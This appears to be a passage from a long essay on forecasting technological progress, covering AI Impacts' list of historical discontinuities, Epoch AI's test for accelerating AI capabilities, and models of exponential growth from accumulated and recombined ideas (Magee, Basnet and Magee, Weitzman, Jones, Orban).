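Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. Neither balloon is among them. The researchers examined 37 trends according to the start of her post and 38 according to its summary. The last column of the table shows roughly how long each record had been running.

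| Date | Event | Metric | Discontinuity in years | Age of the record in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | 220 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 365 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | 375 |
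| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of an object | 227 | Over 130 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 425 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Over 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | 465 |
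| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | 76 |

None of the ten jumps came when its record was young. The youngest record, for superconductors, had been running for 76 years. The pyramid did come early in terms of growth, because the tallest structures had grown only from 5 to 13 metres in the previous seven thousand years.

The definition of a robust discontinuity partly guarantees this result. A jump has to break with a clear trend, and a technology in its first few years doesn't have one, so the list can't show how common early jumps are. The list does include large jumps in fields that had existed for a century or more, so a forecaster can't rule them out just because a technology is old.

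AI Impacts also leaves out the first step from zero. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a scooter brand, whose numbers went from zero to one on the first day of production. Measured in years of earlier progress, that step is infinite. A forecaster using a logarithmic scale has to leave it out anyway, because the scale has no zero.

This exclusion is safe only if the forecast concerns the new invention alone. The number of nuclear weapons also went from zero to one in 1945, but explosives were already about a thousand years old. In that time the best explosives had improved from about half to about twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts argues that when an invention starts at a high level on something important, an older and broader metric will usually jump as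 well. A forecast of the broader metric has to include that jump.

### Sparse records and small fields

Cotton gins, the machines that separate cotton fibre from seeds, support the claim that early jumps may come from gaps in the data. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 increased the weight of cotton one person could process in a day by as much as 10 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. Two obscure machines, from 1747 and 1788, each represented a jump of more than a thousand years. AI Impacts thinks both jumps could easily result from ignorance of other gins in use at the time.

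Long intervals between measurements create a similar problem. The book production data have one value every 50 or 100 years. Grace points out that a noisy series like this will sometimes be a century ahead of its trend by chance.

A false early jump raises the endpoint estimate just as much as a real one, so starting the record later protects against both. Poor records can also hide real jumps. Most of the discontinuities in the study happened after 1800, and Grace suggests this may be because those years have more data. Scarce early data is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of an early jump, but it doesn't suggest that jumps become rarer as a technology matures.

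Some evidence also supports the claim that one person's decision can shift the whole record of a field with few people in it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace could tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. Similarly, one businessman, Cyrus West Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

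Nuclear weapons are a strong counterexample. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and produced the largest jump of the ten. Spending also rose suddenly, since no government had ever spent nearly that much on explosives research. A forecast for a large field may be able to leave out jumps only if the field's size changes gradually.

What people in a field are trying to improve may matter as much as how many people work in it. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each. The six trends in product performance contained two, neither of them large. This fits the idea that progress is smoother where many people work directly on the metric, although six trends is a very small sample. Most technological forecasts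 concern performance, so the ten famous cases probably make jumps look more common than they are in the series that forecasters usually extend.

### Whether a new idea soon reaches a decent version

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers, published a discussion of their disagreement about how suddenly AI will transform the world. In the comments, a reader asked Christiano about algorithms. A better algorithm can enormously reduce a computer's work in a single step. The reader's example was sorting. To put a million items in order, a simple method may need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million.

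Christiano replied that such leaps are rare even on problems that few people study. He thought researchers usually reach a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. AI Impacts found that large, robust discontinuities made up an average of 16% of logarithmic progress in the trends it studied. It had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its higher figure is compatible with Christiano's guess.

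The history of sorting, which the reader supplied, fits Christiano's description. The processing of the 1890 American census already used a fast method, and John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, when electronic computers were just beginning to appear. The reader then conceded that performance generally rises more smoothly than ideas arrive, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. The reader made an exception for the short stage in which a new idea reaches its first decent version.

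If ideas develop that way, a forecaster has a good reason to leave out an early jump, because an idea passes through that stage only once and the slower improvement afterwards is the better guide. But a broad metric such as travel speed depends on a succession of ideas, each with its own early stage. Christiano argued that these stages seldom make the broad metric jump, because a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and is improving gradually by the time it overtakes it. The broad trend then gets steeper without jumping, as he thought had happened when cars replaced horses.

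Another commenter objected that the crude early cars had little effect for years, so their takeover would still have surprised anyone who had invested in horses. The commenter argued that a few inventions have such large effects that an average over all inventions gives little warning of them. This is a fair objection to relying on the old technology's record alone, but someone who also followed the performance of cars would have had more warning.

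Christiano allowed an exception for technologies that are necessarily much better than their predecessors once they work at all. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was probably an example. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes did not have that range until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the first crossing added sixteen years of gradual improvement to the Atlantic speed record all at once.

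Missiles did the same in 1957, cutting the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump, because a missile must fly fast to travel that far.

### Jumps that recur and jumps that change the slope

Leaving out the jump in year 2 gave a perfect forecast because no other jump followed. Suppose instead that tenfold jumps arrive at random, once every 20 years on average, on top of the steady growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. The long-run growth rate is then 0.1 + 1/20, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, so the endpoint estimate that was too high before is now correct.

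The better forecast for the next ten years depends on what the forecaster needs. A forecast that ignores jumps will be exactly right if none occurs, which has a 61% chance. It will be at least ten times too low if there is one jump (30%) or more than one (9%). A forecast at 0.15 a year is correct on average on the logarithmic scale, but it is 3.2 times too high if no jump occurs and 3.2 times too low if exactly one does. Stating the smooth trend and the chance of a jump separately is more informative than either forecast.

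That chance is hard to estimate from a single record. If one jump has occurred in 20 years, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from one jump every 3.6 years to one every 800 years.

In AI Impacts' collection, 14 of the 20 trends with at least one discontinuity of ten years or more had several, but only two of the 12 trends with a large and robust discontinuity had another. Many of the smaller jumps may come from extending the wrong curve. AI Impacts counted eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships and six in their weight when it expected straight-line or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. A forecaster who keeps finding jumps in the same direction should therefore consider whether the curve is wrong before attributing them to chance.

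Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data, which would give a 1% chance of one in a ten-year forecast. AI Impacts considers its figures a loose upper limit because it searched for trends with jumps. But many of its records include centuries of slow progress, and most jumps came after 1800, so the chance for a modern technology could be higher.

A jump can also come with a lasting change in the growth rate. In a pure level shift, like the one in year 2, the trend line moves up and keeps its old slope. In a slope change, the line becomes steeper or flatter from then on. AI Impacts reports several changes of slope at or near a breakthrough:

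| Metric | Breakthrough | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet | 26 km/h a year | 208 km/h a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled vehicles | 3 km/h a year | 264 km/h a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

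Grace saw a fairly sharp change of slope in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 are 70% of the 20 trends that had a discontinuity. At most one of the other 18 trends had a sharp change of slope. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link comes from the method, because the first measurement after a trend steepens lies above the old line, and if measurements are infrequent, it may lie far enough above it to count as a discontinuity.

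For a forecaster, the age of the jump matters more here than its cause. If the jump came early, the forecaster can fit only the years after it and get the right rate, whether or not the slope changed. A recent jump is much riskier to dismiss. If the growth rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year in year 18 of a 20-year record, a forecaster who treats the jump as a one-off and keeps the old rate will be ten times too low after ten years. The alternative is to rely on a slope measured over only two years.

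A steeper slope may not last either. The long plateau in the aircraft speed record began only twenty years after the Fairey Delta 2. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

This problem arises for AI because reasoning models, which are trained to reason step by step, arrived in September 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming problems.

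Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning, so both the level and the slope could change. Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting, moving the cut-off date forward one observation at a time, and judged them mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

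Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics, and the pair of lines performed best across those three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. METR's time horizons have also doubled faster since 2024. Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevented frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

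The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. On that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Several other accelerating curves fit individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise growth rate. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. All three metrics that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

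Fitting two lines also relies on hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because no company had released any yet. The test is therefore better evidence that the trend changed than that anyone could have forecast the change.

Most of the reasons for leaving out early jumps don't apply here, because the jump was about a year and a half old, the data around it were fairly dense, and the field was already large. If the new trend is 2.5 times as steep, a forecaster who dismisses the jump and keeps the old slope will predict two years for gains that take less than ten months.

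AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for discontinuities would probably miss such a change, because it is very high for a field where leading models are often only months old. AI Impacts found no discontinuity that large in either of its AI series, which cover chess and image recognition.

### Whether newer tests produced the bend

The acceleration could also come from the tests. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that newer tests may separate models more sharply than older ones, so that the same improvement in ability produces a larger rise in the score.

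This could happen with METR's tasks, because about a quarter of them are very short software actions and most of the rest are longer projects. If a model's chance of completing a single step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 such steps in a row rises from 36% to 67%. A steadily improving model's score would therefore rise slowly while it masters the short tasks, and faster once its progress depends on the long ones. Lewis finds that scores did start to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered the easiest quarter of the tasks.

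He sees a similar pattern in the ECI. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. If both measures began to favour the same strengths at about the same time, their agreement would be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. WeirdML is a single test that separates models less sharply, so its steady trend fits this explanation. The trend also fits Epoch AI's explanation, so it can't be used to choose between the two.

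Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". The ECI's statistical model already estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, and it may correct for the difference properly. Older benchmarks might also seem to separate models less sharply because most of the models tested on them scored close to zero or close to full marks. Lewis didn't recalculate the index with different subsets of benchmarks, and he expects most of the acceleration would remain if Epoch AI scored each model only on benchmarks older than the model.

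The effect also looks too small to explain the whole acceleration. Even if the trend steepened by as much as the sharpness increased, a factor of 1.5 would not make it two to three times as steep. Lewis gets a factor of about 2 when he removes a step that pulls the estimates towards each other, but that would account only for the bottom of Epoch AI's range. His argument is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the acceleration, but weak evidence that none occurred.

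The dispute over what caused the bend matters less for forecasting next year's score on the same set of tests, because the recent slope is a better starting point than the pre-2024 slope either way. It matters much more once the testers add new tasks. If the new tests separate models more or less sharply than the old ones, the trend could bend again even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

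## Accumulated knowledge and the growing size of each tenfold gain

Starting from a level of 1, successive tenfold gains add 9, 90 and 900 units of performance. These amounts follow from arithmetic, so they are the same whether each step takes a year or a century, and whether or not later engineers learn anything from earlier ones. The last tenfold gain always accounts for 90% of the final level, because performance before it was a tenth of performance after it. Likewise, the last doubling always accounts for half.

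The latest tenfold gain in computing added more than all earlier progress combined simply because it was tenfold. Technologies A, B and C showed the same pattern without any learning between them. Accumulated knowledge can't explain why each tenfold gain is larger in absolute terms, but it might explain why these gains keep arriving at regular intervals.

### The same progress as a falling cost

The pattern reverses when the metric is a cost. The table shows the same three tenfold gains in both forms.

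| | Calculations per dollar | Absolute gain | Cost of 100 calculations | Absolute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | $100 | – |
| After one tenfold gain | 10 | 9 | $10 | $90 |
| After two | 100 | 90 | $1 | $9 |
| After three | 1,000 | 900 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

The two columns matter to different users. With each tenfold drop in price, a payroll office that needs exactly 100 calculations a month saves $90, then $9, then 90 cents, and soon has no reason to care about further progress. A laboratory that spends $100 a month on as many calculations as it can buy gets 900 more, then 9,000 more, then 90,000 more.

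Solar modules show the same reversal. In the central forecast from 2013, the price falls by about 8 cents per watt in the first year and 3 cents in the tenth. Over the same period, the yearly gain in watts per dollar rises from 0.13 to 0.32.

If accumulated knowledge made later gains in performance per dollar larger, it would also have to make later savings in cost per unit of performance smaller, although both metrics describe the same engineering work. A causal claim should not depend on whether the analyst uses a metric or its reciprocal. The time needed for each tenfold change is the same either way, so it is better to ask how accumulated knowledge affects that time.

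### Magee's feedback argument

Suppose engineers need ten years to raise performance from 1 to 10. If they kept adding 9 units every ten years, the next tenfold gain would take 100 years and the one after that 1,000. On a log-linear trend, each tenfold gain takes ten years, so something must enable engineers to increase their yearly gain in proportion to the performance already reached.

In his 2008 talk, Magee attributed this to accumulated knowledge. Performance P depends on the stock of knowledge K through some function f, so P = f(K). Each advance adds to the stock. Engineers learn which designs fail and how to test a proposal quickly, and the better technology lets them do things that were previously impossible. They then use all of this in the next round of work. Magee assumed that performance improves at a rate proportional to f(K), which gives

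dP/dt = a·f(K) = aP

where a is a constant. The solution is the exponential curve, with a as its growth rate.

Inventors probably depend on knowledge of this kind. Magee's examples of inventions that came too early include Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of flying machines and Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer. Both men were imaginative, but the technology available to them was not good enough.

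The assumption of proportionality is the doubtful step. Ten times as much knowledge might make engineers only three times as productive, perhaps because they have already made the easy improvements. Magee argued that proportionality is consistent with the exponential trends in his data, and that a logistic curve, which he had fitted to Moore's early figures, is not. He did not derive it from a study of how engineers work. His argument supports the equation as a description of the trends, but it is not independent evidence that knowledge causes them.

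### How strong the feedback has to be

A more general equation leaves the strength of the feedback open:

dP/dt = aP^φ

The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) determines how much the yearly gain grows as performance improves. When performance is ten times higher, the yearly gain is 10^φ times larger. For any φ other than 1, the time needed to go from P₁ to P₂ is

(P₂^(1−φ) − P₁^(1−φ)) / (a(1−φ))

and at φ = 1 it is ln(P₂/P₁)/a. This gives the following times for successive tenfold gains:

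| φ | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Each tenfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/a | 90/a | 900/a | 10 times as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 4.3/a | 13.7/a | 43.2/a | 3.2 times as long |
| 1 | 2.3/a | 2.3/a | 2.3/a | the same time |
| 1.5 | 1.4/a | 0.43/a | 0.14/a | about a third of the time |
| 2 | 0.9/a | 0.09/a | 0.009/a | a tenth of the time |

At φ = 0, past progress neither helps nor hinders, and each tenfold gain takes ten times as long as the one before. At φ = 0.5, past progress helps, and engineers at a level of 100 add ten times as much each year as they did at a level of 1. Even so, each tenfold gain takes about three times as long as the one before, and the path bends downwards on a logarithmic axis. Evidence that engineers build on earlier work therefore shows only that φ is above zero, while a straight line on that axis requires φ to be 1 if a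 stays constant.

A long record provides a fairly strict test of whether φ is exactly 1. Magee counted seven orders of magnitude of progress in computing before Moore made his forecast. The seventh tenfold gain would have taken four times as long as the first if φ were 0.9, and a quarter as long if φ were 1.1. Most records are much shorter. A technology that improves by 10% a year needs about 24 years for one tenfold gain, and with φ at 0.9 its rate would fall only to about 8% over that period. Ordinary year-to-year noise could easily hide that difference, so a straight line over a few decades is weak evidence that φ is exactly 1.

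Both calculations also treat *a* as constant. If the number of researchers grew, *a* would rise, and the line could stay straight even with φ well below 1.

The value of φ also depends on the choice of metric. If performance follows the equation with exponent φ, its reciprocal, cost, falls according to the same equation with exponent 2 − φ. The two exponents are equal only at φ = 1, where performance and cost both change at a constant percentage rate. Squaring the metric moves φ halfway towards 1. For example, if engineers shrink the spacing on a computer disk equally in both directions, the amount of data per square centimetre is roughly the square of the amount per centimetre. If φ is 0.5 for data per centimetre, it is 0.75 for data per square centimetre. Two researchers could therefore get different exponents from the same disks and both be right, though they would agree that progress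 is slower than exponential.

Above 1, each tenfold gain takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into a finite period. At φ = 2, starting from a level of 1, the solution is

P(t) = 1/(1 − at)

which becomes infinite at time 1/a. Performance has only doubled when half of that time has passed. It has risen tenfold after 90% of the time and a hundredfold after 99%. Someone living through the first half would see very little progress, although the equation driving it never changes. As with the shrinking doubling times in information technology, growth has to change before then, which here means that φ falls or a shrinks.

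### Exponential growth from combined ideas

Magee later worked with Subarna Basnet, also at MIT, on a model that starts from how inventors get their ideas. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) treats invention as the combination of existing ideas, often by analogy between fields. The Wright brothers, for example, compared flying to riding a bicycle, which the rider must constantly balance. They watched how birds use their wing tips to roll, then worked out from a twisted cardboard box how to warp a wing.

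The basic unit in the model is an operating idea, which is a way to use a natural effect for some purpose. For example, it is a scientific fact that light inside a dense material reflects back when it strikes the surface at a shallow enough angle. Using this effect to carry light along a glass fibre is an operating idea. Engineers in fields as different as telecommunications and fingerprinting use this idea, so Basnet and Magee put all operating ideas into a single pool that is open to everyone.

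If the pool contains N ideas, inventors try N/2 pairs at each time step, so that each idea takes part in one attempt on average. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and adds one idea to the pool:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + p/2)

When p is 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5% per step, a growth rate of 0.118 on the natural-logarithm scale used earlier. A tenfold increase takes about 20 steps, whatever the pool's starting size.

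The number of attempts matters more here than the act of combining. Basnet and Magee assume that inventors make more attempts as the pool grows, and acknowledge that the exponential depends on this. If inventors instead started with ten ideas and always tried five pairs per step, they would add 1.25 ideas per step on average, so the pool would take 72 steps to reach 100 ideas and another 720 to reach 1,000. Each idea would still come from earlier ideas, but φ would be zero. Basnet and Magee support their assumption by citing the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers. That makes the assumption realistic, but it also means that accumulated ideas don't produce the exponential by themselves.

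#### Running out of basic ideas

So far, inventors can reuse the same idea in new combinations for ever, which Basnet and Magee consider unrealistic. They therefore distinguish basic ideas, which put a natural effect to use for the first time, from the ideas derived from them, and allow each derived idea to use a given basic idea only once. With n basic ideas, the pool can then hold at most

2ⁿ − 1

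ideas. Five basic ideas allow 31, ten allow 1,023 and twenty allow 1,048,575. The pool grows exponentially at first, then slows as inventors use up the possible combinations, and ends as an S-curve.

New science can raise this ceiling. In the full simulation, a new basic idea appears whenever scientific understanding has grown by a set factor since the last one. The available instruments limit how far science can advance, and they improve as the pool of operating ideas grows. Basnet and Magee ran nine versions, starting with 5, 10 or 20 basic ideas and setting the factor at 1.5, 3 or 5. The pool grew at close to the original rate in seven of them, although one began to stall briefly late in the run. In the other two, which started with five basic ideas and used factors of 3 and 5, growth stopped repeatedly while inventors waited for new science, and the average rate fell to 0.055 and 0.039,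 respectively.

These results follow the same logic as successive S-curves. Each new basic idea doubles the ceiling, and the pool doubles about every six steps, so progress stalls unless science produces a new basic idea about every six steps on average. Basnet and Magee think this resembles the slow, halting progress of the centuries before the late eighteenth century. They concede that nobody can measure how many basic ideas inventors had to start with, so the resemblance doesn't test the results.

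#### From ideas to performance

Every technology draws on the same pool of ideas, yet some improve twenty times as fast as others. Basnet and Magee attribute the difference to two properties of the product itself.

The first is how strongly a technology's components interact. In many machines, changing one part disturbs others, as when a faster chip produces more waste heat. An idea counts as a success only if the whole product improves. If a change to one component affects d components on average, including itself, the number of successful ideas grows as the d-th root of the size of the pool of ideas. If d is 2, engineers need a hundred times as many ideas to get ten times as many successes.

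The other property is scaling, or how much performance changes with size. A blast furnace's capacity depends on its volume and its cost mainly on its surface area, so a furnace 10% larger in each direction gives about 10% more capacity per dollar. Shrinking the features on a computer chip has a much larger effect. It makes the transistors faster and fits more of them into the same area, so calculations per second in a given volume rise with the cube of the reduction, and features 10% smaller give about 37% more. If s is the size and performance is proportional to s^A, then A is 1 for the furnace and −3 for the chip. The rate of progress depends on the magnitude of A but not its sign, because engineers change s in whichever direction improves performance.

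Putting these together gives the growth rate g of a technology's performance:

g = |A| × r / d

where r is the growth rate of the pool. Both properties stay constant, so the line stays straight and only its slope differs. Suppose that one step lasts a year and r is 0.118. A product with a scaling exponent of 3 and no interactions between components (d = 1) doubles its performance every two years. One with a scaling exponent of 1 and a d of 6, which Basnet and Magee consider a reasonable maximum, takes 35 years. The rates differ by a factor of 18, close to the factor of about 22 between the fastest and slowest of Magee's measured technologies. The match is encouraging, but the largest value of d is a judgement and nobody has measured r directly.

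The formula also shows how much depends on the growing number of attempts. If inventors made the same number of attempts every year, the pool of ideas would grow by a constant amount. For the first product, φ would be two-thirds, and each tenfold gain would take about twice as long as the one before. For the second, each tenfold gain would take a million times as long as the one before, because it would need a millionfold increase in ideas.

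#### The evidence for the model

Basnet and Magee draw three new predictions from their formula. One is that technologies that improve faster should also improve less steadily, because the multiplier |A|/d enlarges chance variations in the supply of ideas along with the trend. This would explain the link between speed and noise in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. But if every technology draws on the same pool of ideas, chance variations in the pool should also make all technologies speed up and slow down together. Basnet and Magee do not include this among the predictions they list for testing.

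Basnet and Magee tested the effect of interactions in separate work, using patents to estimate d, and found that technologies with fewer interactions did improve faster. They have only two cases for scaling. Integrated circuits have a scaling exponent at least three times that of combustion engines and improve about seven times as fast, so the remaining factor of about two would have to come from interactions. Basnet and Magee say a proper test would need reliable exponents for at least ten technologies.

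All three predictions concern differences between technologies. Because the formula takes r as given, they could all be right even if the pool of ideas grew exponentially for a reason other than the one in the model. The evidence therefore provides weaker support for Basnet and Magee's explanation of why chips and engines each follow a straight line than for their explanation of why chips improve faster.

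### Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

Basnet and Magee tie the number of attempts to the number of ideas, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Weitzman (1998) compared research to a plant-breeding station that creates new varieties by crossing existing ones. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) sets out his model in equations. N ideas form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many ideas give about a hundred times as many pairs. Ten ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500.

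Suppose breeders try each new pair once and 1% of pairs succeed. In a station with 200 varieties, one new variety makes 200 new pairs possible, which yield about two more varieties. In a station with 2,000, one new variety leads to about twenty more. Because each new variety leads to more successful crosses as the collection grows, the collection grows faster than exponentially. Tsur and Zemel call such growth unrealistic.

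Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a related model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years. This process produces a very long period of slow change and then, inevitably, a sudden take-off. Like the equation with φ = 2, the model shows that a historical break doesn't need a special cause at the time it happens. The date of the take-off depends on how often combinations are assumed to succeed.

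Acceleration of this kind may fit the very long run, but *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that income per person has grown at a steady rate for the past hundred years. Weitzman's explanation was that turning a possible idea into a useful one costs money. While ideas are few, people can afford to investigate all of them, and growth accelerates. Eventually there are far more possible ideas than anyone can pay to develop, and the research budget limits growth.

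In Tsur and Zemel's notation, slightly changed, the number of useful ideas added per year is

dN/dt = sY / c(N)

where Y is the economy's output, s is the share of it that goes into research, and c(N) is the expected cost of producing one useful idea. This cost falls at first, because a larger choice of pairs makes success cheaper. It then approaches a minimum and stays there.

An invented economy shows how this produces steady growth. It has 1,000 useful ideas, produces $1 billion a year, and spends 5% of that on research. If each new idea costs $1 million, the $50 million budget produces 50 ideas, or 5% of the stock. When the economy has 10,000 ideas and ten times the output, the budget is $500 million and produces 500 ideas, again 5% of the stock. Here φ is 1 because output grows in proportion to ideas, research spending grows in proportion to output, and the cost of an idea stays the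 same. If the cost instead rose with the square root of the number of ideas, the larger budget would produce only 158 ideas, or 1.6% of the stock, and φ would be 0.5.

The huge number of combinations no longer appears in this calculation. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) likewise criticizes Weitzman's model because combinatorics has essentially no formal role in its long-run growth rate. Combinations only ensure that researchers never run out of things to try. The steady rate comes from the assumptions about money and cost, and the assumption most open to doubt is that the cost of a useful idea stays constant.

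Tsur and Zemel add that recombination doesn't guarantee growth. Weitzman fixed the share of output that goes into research, while Tsur and Zemel let people choose it. In their version, an economy grows in the long run only if the return on investment exceeds people's preference for consuming now and the economy starts with enough capital. In a poorer economy, research may never be profitable, and the economy then stagnates, however many combinations remain untried.

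#### Jones's alternative

Jones gives combinations a larger role by asking how good the best one is. Suppose, for example, that each set of ingredients makes one recipe, and that recipe quality is random and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so very good recipes are very rare. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, and the best has an expected quality of about 7.5. Twenty allow about a million, with an expected best of about 14.4, and forty allow about a trillion, with an expected best of about 28.

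The number of recipes grows much faster than the number of ingredients, but the quality of the best recipe grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients, because very good recipes are so rare. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. Jones thus obtains exponential progress without assuming that extremely good ideas are common, an assumption some earlier economists had thought necessary. But the model still requires exponential growth in the number of ingredients, just as Basnet and Magee's requires exponential growth in the number of attempts.

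In a paper on pharmaceuticals, Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, describes the empirical evidence on combinatorial growth as thin and says that people have mostly treated the idea as a metaphor. Chemists often develop drugs by varying and recombining known structures, and Teng separates these drugs from fundamentally novel ones. In another version of the paper, Teng fits a model to the industry and concludes that growth can continue as recombination becomes more common. This result counters the worry that recombination crowds out new ideas until progress stops, at least within the model and for one industry.

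Weitzman's constraint would weaken if machines could do the research. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* discusses economic models of this. If machines did all the work of invention, better technology would also mean more and better researchers, and growth would accelerate. If people still had to do some essential part of it, that part could hold the rest back, and growth could remain steady.

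### Absolute and relative acceleration

Progress on a log-linear trend accelerates in absolute but not relative terms, and only relative acceleration means that φ is above 1. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025), a proposal for detecting unusually fast progress in AI, blurs this distinction.

Orban borrows from mechanics, where velocity is the first derivative of position, acceleration the second, and the rate of change of acceleration the third. He calls the third derivative of a capability metric a "jolt", and defines growth as superexponential when it is positive. To compare technologies, he divides it by the current level:

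J = P‴ / P

The three marks indicate the third derivative. He presents a sustained positive J as evidence that a technology's capacity to improve is growing at an accelerating pace.

A plain exponential passes this test. If P is exp(kt), each differentiation multiplies it by k, so the third derivative is k³·exp(kt) and J is k³, which is positive for any growing exponential, however slow. A metric that doubles every two years has a J of 0.042, and a savings account at 3% interest has a J of 0.00003, though neither grows faster than exponentially.

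Some slower paths also pass. Performance that follows the general feedback equation has a positive third derivative whenever φ is above one-half. At φ = 0.75, J is positive throughout, even though each tenfold gain takes 1.8 times as long as the one before. J is also positive for performance that rises with the square root of time, even though the absolute gains per unit of time are shrinking. A logistic curve passes below 21% of its ceiling, fails between 21% and 79%, and passes again above 79%, where its growth is slowing.

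Orban also suggests a version without units:

J_N = P‴·P / (P′·P″)

J_N is 1 for every exponential and 2φ − 1 under the feedback equation. Among the curves that equation produces, a threshold of 1, rather than zero, would separate exponential from faster growth.

He acknowledges part of the problem, writing that a positive third derivative is necessary but not sufficient for doubling times to shrink. In the next paragraph, however, he calls shrinking doubling times "a direct consequence of a positive jolt". Strictly, a positive third derivative isn't even necessary. The third derivative can be negative for a while if the percentage growth rate is still rising but quickly levelling off.

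A simpler test needs only the second derivative. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage growth rate is rising, which is the same as an upward bend on a logarithmic axis. In symbols, the condition is

P·P″ / (P′)² > 1

and under the feedback equation the left-hand side equals φ. Avoiding the third derivative also reduces the effect of measurement error. Take four yearly values of a metric that doubles every two years: 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83. The third difference, a rough estimate of the third derivative, is 0.07. If each measurement has a random error of about 10%, the typical error in that third difference is 0.8, eleven times the quantity itself.

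Orban smooths the data before taking derivatives, and his detector also looks at the shape and duration of a change, so it may do better than the definition alone. In tests on simulated data, it found 95% of the jolts with little noise and 85% with a lot, while false alarms rose from 5% to 15%. The simulations included exponential and logistic curves for comparison. He did not test the detector on measurements of real AI systems, and he says the claim about AI still needs such data.

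Because the test uses absolute changes, its result also depends on whether it is applied to a metric or its inverse. If a price falls by a constant percentage each year, its third derivative is negative, while the third derivative of the quantity a dollar buys is positive. Solar modules, whose price has fallen steadily, would pass the test in watts per dollar and fail it in dollars per watt.

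## Rising research effort as a rival explanation

The feedback argument requires φ to be exactly 1 because it assumes constant research effort. In many fields, however, firms and governments now spend far more on research than they did a few decades ago. The straight line may instead persist because a growing number of researchers offsets the decline in the percentage improvement each one achieves.

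### Jones's equation

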